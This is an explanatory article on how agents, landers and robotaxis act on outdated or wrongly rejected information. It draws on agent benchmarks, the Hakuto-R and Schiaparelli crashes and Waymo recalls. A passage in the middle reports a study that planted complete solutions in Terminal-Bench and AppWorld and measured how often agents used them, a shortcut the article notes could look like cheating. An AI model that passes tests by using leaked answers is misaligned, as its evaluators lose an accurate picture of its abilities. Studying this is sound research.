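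The researchers tested 18 models on 600 episodes. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 84 per cent of the feasible requests to control a device immediately, but in only 34 to 50 per cent of the feasible scheduling requests, depending on the type. GPT-5.1 did better on scheduling, with 56 to 72 per cent, but took three to five times as long. Feedback explains part of the gap between immediate control and scheduling. In more than 40 per cent of the successful immediate-control episodes, the agent made an invalid call and corrected it after reading the error message.

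When Seo and colleagues instructed the agent to review its schedule before and after it ran, it recovered from at most 18.5 per cent of its failures on one type of request and from none on another. When the system immediately reported failed commands, the agent recovered from 55 to 67 per cent. They treat this as an upper limit, since a real home has no perfect detector of failed commands. The experiment is good evidence that silent failures are hard to correct, but it doesn't measure how agents cope with unexpected changes in a home. Most of GPT-4.1's scheduling errors were its own mistakes, such as operating the wrong device or miscalculating a time. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models in simulated homes with up to 135 devices and likewise found them fairly good at explicit control but unreliable at automation.

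Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, include a simulated robot alongside three kinds of software task: using websites, operating a computer and querying databases. They collected more than 3,100 runs and sorted the failures into seven categories, one of which covers disturbances in the environment and changes that the agent doesn't detect. Their four examples of this category involve different mechanisms:

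- A database administrator renames some columns, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names. This is a stale observation.
- A web page loads slowly behind a pop-up banner, and the agent acts as though it has already reached the next profile. It has treated an expected event as having happened.
- A robot's gripper fails at random and drops a block, and the robot continues without looking again.
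- A computer refuses a command for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if the command had worked. Nothing in the environment changed here, and the agent had an error message to read.

The category is therefore broader than stale observations, so its size would overstate how common they are. Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5 per cent of failures to a larger group that combines this category with misunderstood instructions, planning errors and accumulated mistakes. A language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 40 failures, it agreed well with one human annotator (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so assigning the categories involves some judgement.

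Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of how often outdated knowledge of software causes faults. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, they examined 385 faults from 40 agent projects and traced 21.9 per cent to dependency drift, in which the outside software that a program relies on has changed version. These were faults in the code for developers to repair, so the figure does not show how often an agent meets a change during a task. None of the studies in this section tested a real robot or a real building.

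### Expiry times, second looks and conditional writes

The simplest remedy is to give each record an expiry time, after which the agent treats the fact as unknown. The rule for looking again gives a suitable limit, which is six hours for shelf 14. A single limit for everything would work badly, because a wall stays put for years and a forklift for seconds. Even a well-chosen limit leaves some risk. Just before the six hours are up, 2.5 per cent of records like the one for shelf 14 are wrong, and the crate appeared in bay 6 only 25 minutes after the robot looked. Once a record expires, the agent also has less information to plan with until it looks again.

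Looking again immediately before acting makes *t* very short. If the robot checks shelf 14 and reaches for the carton 30 seconds later, the chance that someone has moved the shelf in between is about 1 in 29,000, compared with nearly 1 in 10 for the day-old record. This works less well for facts that change quickly. If somebody steps into the aisle every ten minutes on average, there is a 5 per cent chance that a person has entered in the 30 seconds since the robot looked.

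Software can close the gap completely with a conditional write, which succeeds only if the condition the agent checked still holds. In a common version, the database gives each record a number that goes up with every change. The agent reads that room 12 is free and that its record is at version 7, then asks the database to reserve the room only if the record is still at version 7. The database compares the numbers and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so no other write to the record can take effect in between. If another guest has booked the room in the meantime, the record is at version 8, the request fails, and the agent has to read the record again and choose again.

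A conditional write checks only the conditions that the agent included. It can also fail unnecessarily, for instance because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the record, but then the agent only has to try again. More importantly, it checks only the record of the room, which may be wrong. If the receptionist has given a guest the key at the desk without entering it in the system, the agent's reservation will succeed even though the room is occupied.

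### Why physical actions are hard to make conditional

A database can hold back other changes because every change has to pass through it, but the driver with the crate can enter bay 6 without the robot's permission. Lowering a pallet also takes several seconds, and the bay has to stay empty the whole time. If something breaks, the robot can't undo the damage the way a database can discard a half-finished write. The robot also relies on a camera to estimate whether the bay is empty, so the check may be wrong even at the moment the robot makes it.

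Moving machines also take time to stop, so even frequent checks cannot prevent every collision. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.4 metres to stop. If someone pushes a trolley into its path closer than that, the robot will hit it.

Engineers can get closer to a conditional action by controlling the surroundings. A gate that locks while the robot is in the bay keeps the driver out, much as the database holds back other writes. But the gate works only if everyone uses it, and it delays their work. A pressure sensor on the forks can stop the pallet at the first resistance, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the contact.

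Scheduled actions are harder still, because hours may pass between deciding and acting. Seo and colleagues suggest that agents rehearse a schedule in a fast simulation of the home before committing to it. A rehearsal should reveal a miscalculated time or a device the agent forgot to switch on. But it starts from the present state of the home, so it can't include a plate someone adds to the dishwasher an hour later.

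### Training agents on scenarios that change

Most environments used to train language-model agents change only when the agent acts, so the agent gets little practice at noticing other changes. Yang and colleagues' DynaWeave modifies existing tasks by inserting events that the agent does not cause. A language model proposes plausible events, such as a cancelled trip or a typhoon warning at the destination, and automated checks and a separate review remove those that would not affect the task. An event can occur after a set amount of simulated time, at random, or directly after the agent takes a particular action. The researchers can use this last kind of timing to reproduce a check-then-act error exactly, by having another guest book the hotel room just after the agent confirms that it is free.

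The program that judges success has to change too, because the original answer may no longer be right. The strict form of the system accepts a revised judging program only if that program rejects the old solution and accepts one that adapts to the event. Yang and colleagues generated 2,095 scenarios across 36 software environments and recorded a larger model solving them. They then trained three small Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, to imitate the recordings. They tested these models on Gaia2, ToolMaze and CostBench, a travel-planning test in which prices and available tools change.

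| Model size | Gaia2, average of five groups (%) | CostBench, tasks completed (%) | ToolMaze, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.4 → 1.3 | 3.0 → 70.3 | 18.5 → 23.5 |
| 4 billion | 3.3 → 5.0 | 72.4 → 90.8 | 26.3 → 30.0 |
| 9 billion | 4.6 → 8.5 | 86.8 → 92.4 | 30.6 → 32.3 |

Every score improved, and none of the three tests was part of the training material. Some of the improvement probably comes from better general skill with tools. The smallest model made invalid calls in 20 per cent of cases on CostBench before training and in almost none afterwards, and it also improved on ToolMaze tasks in which nothing failed. A comparison using the middle model gives better evidence that the changing scenarios themselves contributed. It completed 24.1 per cent of the ToolMaze tasks with failing tools after training on 1,048 recordings of all kinds, but only 19.1 per cent after training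 on the same number of recordings with no changes to the state of the environment.

The gains were smallest where stale observations cause the most trouble. After training, the largest model's score rose from zero to 2.1 per cent on Gaia2's adaptation tasks and from zero to 1.0 per cent on its timed tasks. On ToolMaze tasks with permanently wrong output and no error message, it rose from 10.0 to 10.25 per cent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models still struggle to recognise unreliable information and to decide when to check it again, and suggest that the training scenarios may have included too few changes of this sort. More recordings of the same kind may not help much, since training on half of the existing ones already produced most of the improvement on CostBench.

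## When new evidence does not correct the agent's estimate

A second look helps only if it changes the agent's estimate. The robot in aisle C kept reaching for shelf 14 even after its camera had shown bare floor. For quantities such as height, speed and position, engineers often use a Kalman filter to decide how far a new reading should change the estimate. The filter combines a prediction with a sensor reading, giving more weight to the less uncertain one.

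### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Suppose a lander uses a filter to estimate its height above the ground. A second ago the estimate was 1,050 m, and the lander is falling at 50 metres per second, so the filter predicts a height of 1,000 m. The speed is inexact, so the filter slightly increases the uncertainty of its estimate. Say the standard deviation is now 20 m for the prediction and 10 m for the altimeter's readings.

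The altimeter reads 1,010 m. The filter subtracts the prediction from the reading, which gives an innovation of 10 m, and then calculates how much of that innovation to add to the prediction:

K = V ÷ (V + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × innovation

new variance = (1 − K) × V

Here *V* is the variance of the prediction (20² = 400) and *R* is the variance of the sensor (10² = 100). The gain *K* is therefore 0.8, and the new estimate is 1,008 m with a standard deviation of about 9 m. The gain sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the sensor reading, from not at all at 0 to all the way at 1.

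Sensors sometimes return wildly wrong readings, so engineers usually add a rejection limit. If the filter's figures are right, innovations have a standard deviation of √(V + R), or 22.4 m. A common limit is three standard deviations, which is 67 m here. Only about 1 good reading in 370 would fall outside it, so the limit seems to do little harm.

Suppose the lander crosses a cliff edge and the ground drops by 200 m. The altimeter correctly reads 1,200 m. The innovation is 200 m, or 8.9 standard deviations, so the filter discards the reading and keeps its estimate of 1,000 m. If the prediction's uncertainty had been 100 m, the same innovation would have been 2.0 standard deviations. The filter would have accepted the reading with a gain of 0.99 and moved its estimate to about 1,198 m.

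The filter will also discard the readings that follow, because they all differ from its predictions by about 200 m. Its stated uncertainty grows while it accepts no readings. If the variance grows by 25 m² each second, the limit widens to 200 m after about 158 seconds. But the lander is descending at 50 metres per second. After 20 seconds, the filter's estimated altitude is zero while the lander is still 200 m up, and the lander reaches the ground 4 seconds later.

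A long flat plain before the cliff makes this worse, because each reading that agrees with the prediction reduces the filter's stated uncertainty. With the same figures, the prediction's standard deviation would settle at about 8 m and the rejection limit would tighten to 38 m. The stated uncertainty would be lowest just before the cliff, because the filter's model of how height changes does not include cliffs.

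### Hakuto-R rejected a correct altitude

The Hakuto-R lunar lander crashed in much this way in April 2023. According to the flight data analysis that its Japanese builder published a month later (ispace, 2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 km and behaved as expected for roughly an hour. At the scheduled landing time, it was upright and moving at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was actually about 5 km above the surface. At that speed, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander continued to sink slowly until its fuel ran out, and then it fell.

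On its way to the landing site, the lander flew over a crater rim about 3 km high. The measured altitude rose sharply as the ground fell away, and it differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed. The software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, citing the company's briefing, that the sensor, a laser rangefinder, had measured the change correctly. Without that data, the computer relied on the altitude it expected at that point in the mission, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*.

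ispace did not say whether the lander used a Kalman filter, but its rule worked like the rejection limit in the example. The rim accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error. The rest may have built up during the descent, since an altitude calculated from expected motion drifts when no reading corrects it.

Engineers included the rule so that the lander could keep flying steadily if the altimeter broke. But ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. This account comes from ispace rather than an independent inquiry, though in it the company blames its own software and testing.

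### Schiaparelli accepted a correct distance and a wrong tilt

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli Mars lander in October 2016 even though the lander's software used the altimeter. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry board as ESA's inspector general, sets out its findings in *ExoMars 2016*.

The Schiaparelli lander tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation rates measured by its gyroscopes. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the gyroscopes could measure, and the sensor unit raised a flag indicating that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the limiting rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second.

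Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate their simulations had shown to be possible, that would add only about 2 degrees of imaginary rotation. The flag stayed up much longer, and the error grew to about 165 degrees. The lander soon settled almost straight below its parachute, but according to its estimate it was nearly upside down.

The radar then began to measure the distance to the ground, and it worked correctly. To convert that distance to an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of about −3.9 km. The software checked the radar readings against its other estimates, and the check failed for more than five seconds. A rule then made the software use the readings anyway, because the lander could not land without the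 radar.

The lander's estimated altitude was negative, which was impossible but met the conditions for the last stage of landing. The lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. The software was set to switch the thrusters off once the lander's calculated energy was low enough, and the large negative altitude made that energy very low. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

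The board found no sign that the sensor unit had malfunctioned, and the software had performed as its designers specified. The designers' model of the parachute left out the rapid changes in its area as it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same deployment with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. ESA's team had not expected such motion, so it had not treated saturation as a danger.

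### A disagreement does not identify its cause

Hakuto-R would have kept a usable altitude estimate if its software had accepted every reading. But Schiaparelli's error arose because its software accepted the capped rotation rate as a real measurement. Rejecting surprising readings wouldn't have saved Schiaparelli either, because the surprising reading came from the radar it needed to land.

An innovation measures how far a reading is from a prediction. It can serve as an alarm, but it doesn't indicate whether the reading or the prediction is wrong. The designers of both landers had decided in advance to suspect the altimeter. Tolker-Nielsen reports that Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar faults as an explanation for a failed comparison, and that the software assumed the estimated tilt was perfect.

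Other evidence could have shown whether to trust the estimate or the sensor. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. The board recommended simple checks of this kind, such as whether the estimated altitude was negative or had changed from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. For Hakuto-R, a terrain map of the final route would have shown that the altitude reading should jump by about 3 km at the crater rim, so the jump would have confirmed the lander's position instead of casting doubt on the sensor.

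### Language-model agents that see and do not update

An agent in a simulated kitchen needs a knife. The description of the countertop mentions one, but the agent then reasons that it still has to find a knife and searches elsewhere. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases like this from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, to find out when the wrong belief appears.

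They stopped the agent at a chosen point and asked it a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", then subtracted the same measurement taken without any history. The sign of the result shows which answer the history supports, and its size is a rough measure of confidence.

Before the relevant action, the agents had no strong belief. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong and incorrect one. The result then changed the belief only slightly, and on average it stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The vending agents made a similar error when they treated a delivery as complete on its due date, but they had not seen evidence to the contrary.

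The researchers chose cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so a wrong final belief was expected. The timing of the error is more informative, because it appeared as soon as the agent acted. The agent's expectation of what its action would do therefore seems to have produced the error. In a further test, the researchers added a correct description of the current state to the agents' input. The agents' beliefs became correct and their success rates rose markedly. This suggests that they could choose suitable actions when their estimate was right, although the added description may also have contained facts that the original observation did not.

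Agents also ignore information that would solve their whole task. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would find them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, notes and calendars through simulated apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts at each task.

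On Terminal-Bench, the models came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, a single command gave a complete answer. The models saw its help text in more than 90 per cent of runs but used the command in at most 6.3 per cent. gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5 per cent of runs and used the command in 0.5 per cent, and its AppWorld success rate rose by only 2.6 points, to 43.1 per cent.

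These rates alone don't show whether an agent overlooked the solution or avoided it because using it looked like cheating. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench, from 18 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 46 per cent at its highest. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

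In an experiment by Engländer and colleagues, training on a narrow range of tasks made an agent better at solving them in the expected way but less likely to try another. They trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on more varied command-line tasks. The AppWorld-trained copy solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, 44.2 per cent against 34.5. But over ten attempts it solved slightly fewer tasks than the other copy, and it used the planted solution on only 26.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent.

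A language-model agent may also lose track of where it is. For example, it may issue a command meant for one folder while it is in another. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found such errors among 142 failed runs on airline, retail, file-system, customer-management and medical tasks. For each run, they recorded the first wrong step that the agent did not later correct. They counted lost position together with failures to find necessary information, and this combined category made up 30 per cent of failures for GPT-4.1, 27 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 29 per cent for o3.

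To address this, Song and colleagues changed the software around the agent so that it explicitly reports each change in the agent's position. Together with several other changes, such as moving calculations and rule checks out of the model, this raised average success by 6.7 to 12.5 per cent. The combined figure doesn't show how much the position reports contributed.

### Where the comparison with a filter fails

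At every step, a typical language-model agent has to work out the current situation from a growing text of past actions and observations. It has no equivalent of a Kalman filter's gain, which an engineer can calculate before launch, so its belief inertia is not literally a gain set too low.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that two histories may support exactly the same belief and still lead a language model to different actions, because their wording or order differs. A Kalman filter, by contrast, treats the next reading the same way whichever history produced its current estimate and variance. The paper also describes the opposite of inertia, in which a single informative observation makes an agent settle on the wrong explanation. The same agent can therefore update too slowly in one situation and too quickly in another, and no single adjustment would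 fix both.

Hakuto-R's software rejected the reading under an explicit rule, and its engineers could find the moment in the flight data. The kitchen agent, by contrast, had no rule for ignoring knives, and the observation stayed in its text, where the agent might still use it later. Wang and colleagues needed a special probe just to find out what the agent believed.

### Stating more uncertainty

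The simplest remedy for a filter is to make its prediction less certain. In the first example, raising the prediction's standard deviation from 20 m to 100 m made the filter accept the correct reading. But if the ground is flat and the altimeter wrongly reads 1,200 m, the filter does the same calculation, accepts the reading and moves its estimate to 1,198 m, which is 198 m too high.

A filter set to accept larger jumps removes less of the altimeter's error. To accept a jump of 3 km like the one at Hakuto-R's crater rim, with a limit of three standard deviations, the filter would need a stated uncertainty of about 1,000 m. Its gain would then be 0.9999, so it would copy the altimeter almost exactly, including most of its faults. It would be better to raise the uncertainty only where the terrain is rough, but the designers would need to know where that is.

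Designers can also test whether their stated uncertainty is large enough. Schiaparelli's team ran many simulations under randomly varied conditions, but all of them used the same inadequate parachute model. Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends adding a worst-case analysis, which sets the most influential conditions to their worst expected values at the same time. This analysis depends less on assumed probabilities, though engineers still have to think of the right conditions.

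### Keeping several explanations

The lander could keep both explanations and use later readings to choose between them, instead of accepting or rejecting the reading at once. Suppose that at any moment there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the altimeter is faulty, in which case it may return any value from 0 to 10,000 m, and a 1 in 100 chance that the ground has just changed height, in which case the prediction's standard deviation is 100 m. By Bayes' rule, after a reading of 1,200 m, changed ground is about 55 times as likely as a faulty altimeter.

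If the designers put the chance of a cliff much lower, at one in a million, the odds after the same reading are about 180 to 1 in favour of a fault. But a faulty altimeter that returns random values is unlikely to give the same height twice. If the second reading matches the first, after allowing for the descent, the odds shift to about 3 to 2 in favour of changed ground. A third matching reading raises them to more than 400 to 1. Three readings are therefore enough to correct the lander's estimate, even though its designers badly underestimated the chance of a cliff.

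Checking whether an altimeter's readings match works when the assumed fault would scatter them. An altimeter that always read 200 m too high would also give matching readings, and the lander would need another instrument to expose the error. Schiaparelli had a radar as well as a gyroscope, and the board believed that it might have landed safely even after the gyroscope error if the software had used the radar to work out the lander's tilt.

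Keeping every explanation soon becomes impractical. If each reading may be good or bad, ten readings allow 1,024 combinations, so the software has to drop the least likely ones as it goes. It may discard the true explanation before the evidence for it arrives.

### Giving language-model agents an explicit belief

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce belief inertia by having agents write out their beliefs. At each step the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the new observation, and revises a short description of the situation. This procedure resembles a filter, but the expectation isn't a true prediction because the model writes it with the new observation already in its input.

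The method improved performance in all 54 comparisons in the main results, by 0.7 to 31.6 percentage points. The table shows success rates with and without the method for three of the agents, on test tasks that did not appear in training.

| Agent | ALFWorld (%) | VirtualHome (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before acting | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
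| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, trained by imitation | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, trained by trial and error | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The small models trained with the method gained far more than DeepSeek, which was only told to follow it. DeepSeek gained less than one point on VirtualHome, where it had plenty of room to improve, so telling a capable model to check its beliefs may achieve little.

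A language model could also rely on a separate program to keep track of its beliefs. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* kept the agent's language model unchanged and varied only the information the agent could request. An agent looking for an egg could ask where it might be and receive a list of places with probabilities. The program ruled out each place the agent had searched and shared its probability among the rest. With five equally likely places, finding no egg in the fridge raises the probability of each of the other four from 20 to 25 per cent.

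The comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three text-based games. Agents with access to both the belief and a check on whether their next action was valid always did better than agents with neither. The two smaller models also played with a version that reported only what the agent had already seen. They did consistently better with the full belief, so the benefit did not come from memory alone. In a variant where some hiding places were much more likely than others, removing the probabilities from the list left final success about the same but slowed the search. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two games it had nearly mastered and much more in the third, where it had to navigate a grid with a limited view.

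One of Sonnet's tasks was to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief program, Sonnet searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of moves. With the program, it found the egg, partly because the program's list left out places where the game never puts eggs. Some of the gain therefore came from extra knowledge about the game rather than better use of observations. The researchers wrote accurate belief rules by hand for each game, so the experiment shows the value of a correct belief but not how an agent could obtain one.

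Those rules would also cause trouble in a real kitchen because they give a searched place a probability of zero, which is safe only if searches never miss anything and nobody moves the egg. Suppose the agent overlooks an egg in one search out of ten. After one unsuccessful search of the fridge, the probability that the egg is there should still be about 2.4 per cent. If the program sets it to zero and the egg is there, the agent will search everywhere else first and may never return to the fridge.

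Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine goes further in separating belief from action. A program outside the language model updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the model receives only those probabilities, not the record of past actions and observations. They tested it on a small puzzle, in which an agent listens at two doors to work out which hides a tiger, and on a simulated network attack. They report higher returns, better-calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions than with an ordinary language-model agent or one that tracked its beliefs in prose.

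The program needs a list of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, and the researchers supplied both. If those probabilities are wrong, the program will calculate a wrong belief, as the agent on the four squares did. An earlier version of the algorithm mistakenly left out the prediction step, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change. If the true state is missing from the list, an odd detail in the raw observations might be the only clue, and the language model never receives it because the history is hidden.

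## When the model has no category or response: robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

A row of traffic cones across a lane means that the lane is closed. A car's software may detect every cone and measure its position to within a few centimetres but still treat the cones as separate obstacles. If the cones are 15 metres apart and the car is 2 metres wide, it can easily fit between them. A sharper camera would not help, because the software is missing the meaning of the row as a whole.

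A car has to recognise objects and signals such as cones, signs and flashing lights. It then has to put them into the right category, such as a closed lane, and have a suitable response to that category. A car that drives through a row of cones may have detected them but failed to categorise them correctly or lacked a suitable response.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides unusually well-documented examples. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even after repairing them. Such a recall is usually a wireless software update. Waymo wrote the filings itself and left the cause field blank in those on school buses, flooded lanes and construction zones, so any explanation has to come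 from its descriptions of the defect and the events.

The May 2025 recall that NBC Washington covered involved a failure of recognition. Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar thin barriers, and its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with them between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had also issued recalls because its software might mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle or respond badly to poles, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

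### School buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The car came from a side street on the bus's right and passed in front of it, according to NHTSA. It drove past children getting off and then past the stop arm on the bus's left side. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, recognition failed at least partly because the car had a poor view.

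In Austin, Texas, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and describes how this happened. The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features were sensible because robotaxis in San Francisco had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

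The cars that stopped had recognised the bus and responded suitably, but they then wrongly predicted that they were in the way, and a second response to that prediction overrode the first. This was a mismatch by the test of replacing the agent's estimate with the true state, because a car with a correct estimate would have had no such reason to move. Waymo changed the priorities so that staying put for a school bus now outranks getting out of the way. The car can still make the same wrong prediction without acting on it in front of a school bus.

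Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided on a formal recall in December. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the defect. But Austin school district police had cited Waymo cars 20 times by 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). The defect in the filing was therefore probably not the only reason its cars were passing buses.

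### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying that on faster roads they might "slow but not stop" for such water.

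The software recognised the water and seems to have had at least a rough category for dangerous water. The filing does not explain why the car kept going. Stopping suddenly on a fast road is risky because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If we assign a harm of 100 to entering impassable water and 5 to stopping, the car should stop when it estimates more than a 5 per cent chance that the water is impassable.

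If the car estimated that chance at 3 per cent because it badly underestimated the depth, the failure was a mismatch between its internal model and the environment. If it estimated the chance at 30 per cent and drove on anyway, or its software had no rule for stopping at water on fast roads, its response was at fault, and even a perfect depth measurement might not have saved it. The filing's wording suggests that the response was at fault, so mismatch is at most part of the explanation.

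On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't change how it responds to one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Later that month Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the April restrictions had apparently not kept them away from every flood.

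### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. In June 2026, it recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of such rides. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) describes thirteen entries into construction zones on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing an adjacent lane and entered the construction area.

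Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one of the May incidents in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He was travelling home to San Francisco when the lanes began to merge. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the first case, the cars could have detected every cone without classifying the lane as closed. In the second, a car might have classified the lane as closed and still chosen the gap between the cones as the safest way past another hazard. The filing doesn't identify the other hazards or which cause applied to which car.

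Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. On 16 June, it began installing software that recognized construction zones better and ranked them higher relative to other hazards. The software also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone, which is useful even when the software remains unsure of the category. Waymo also began identifying planned construction in advance and giving more remote help to cars that entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

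### Closed lanes and a moving roadblock

The incidents resumed in the autumn. In its account of recall 26E086, TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

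The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police create one by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while others clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass. It briefly moved onto the shoulder before officers blocked it too, according to TecnoAndroid.

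A traffic break closes lanes without cones or barriers. A car could detect the police vehicle, its lights and its speed and still classify it as a slow vehicle to overtake. Or the car might have a category for police activity but no rule for staying behind the police vehicle. The published accounts don't show which happened. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles can identify everything on the road but often can't understand context.

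The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, and said there had been no crashes or injuries. On 20 November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

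### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo filed recall 26E087 on the same day, for the same number of vehicles. On 8 May 2026 one of its cars approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line, but cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. According to TecnoAndroid's account of the filing, the car moved off when the junction appeared clear and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

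The collision was probably the one in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces a report that Waymo submitted from Austin that month. The published text leaves out the day, but the circumstances fit. The other car had entered the junction on an officer's instructions. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph and slowed to yield, but the two cars collided and both needed towing. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo recorded the junction as within the system's approved operating limits.

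The car recognised the officer and responded correctly to the signal, then behaved as though the order had lapsed. TecnoAndroid infers that the system did not store the gesture. The warehouse robot made the opposite mistake by relying on an old record of shelf 14 for too long. Software needs different rules for discarding different kinds of information. A shelf's recorded position becomes less reliable with age, but an officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, however long a lorry blocks the car's view.

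Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

### Why the incidents continued after the remedies

The slow rollout of a software update explains some of the later school bus incidents. The Austin school district counted five in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated its software, but the update didn't reach every car until 17 November. The delay cannot explain an incident on 1 December, when a car passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating two more from 12 and 14 January 2026.

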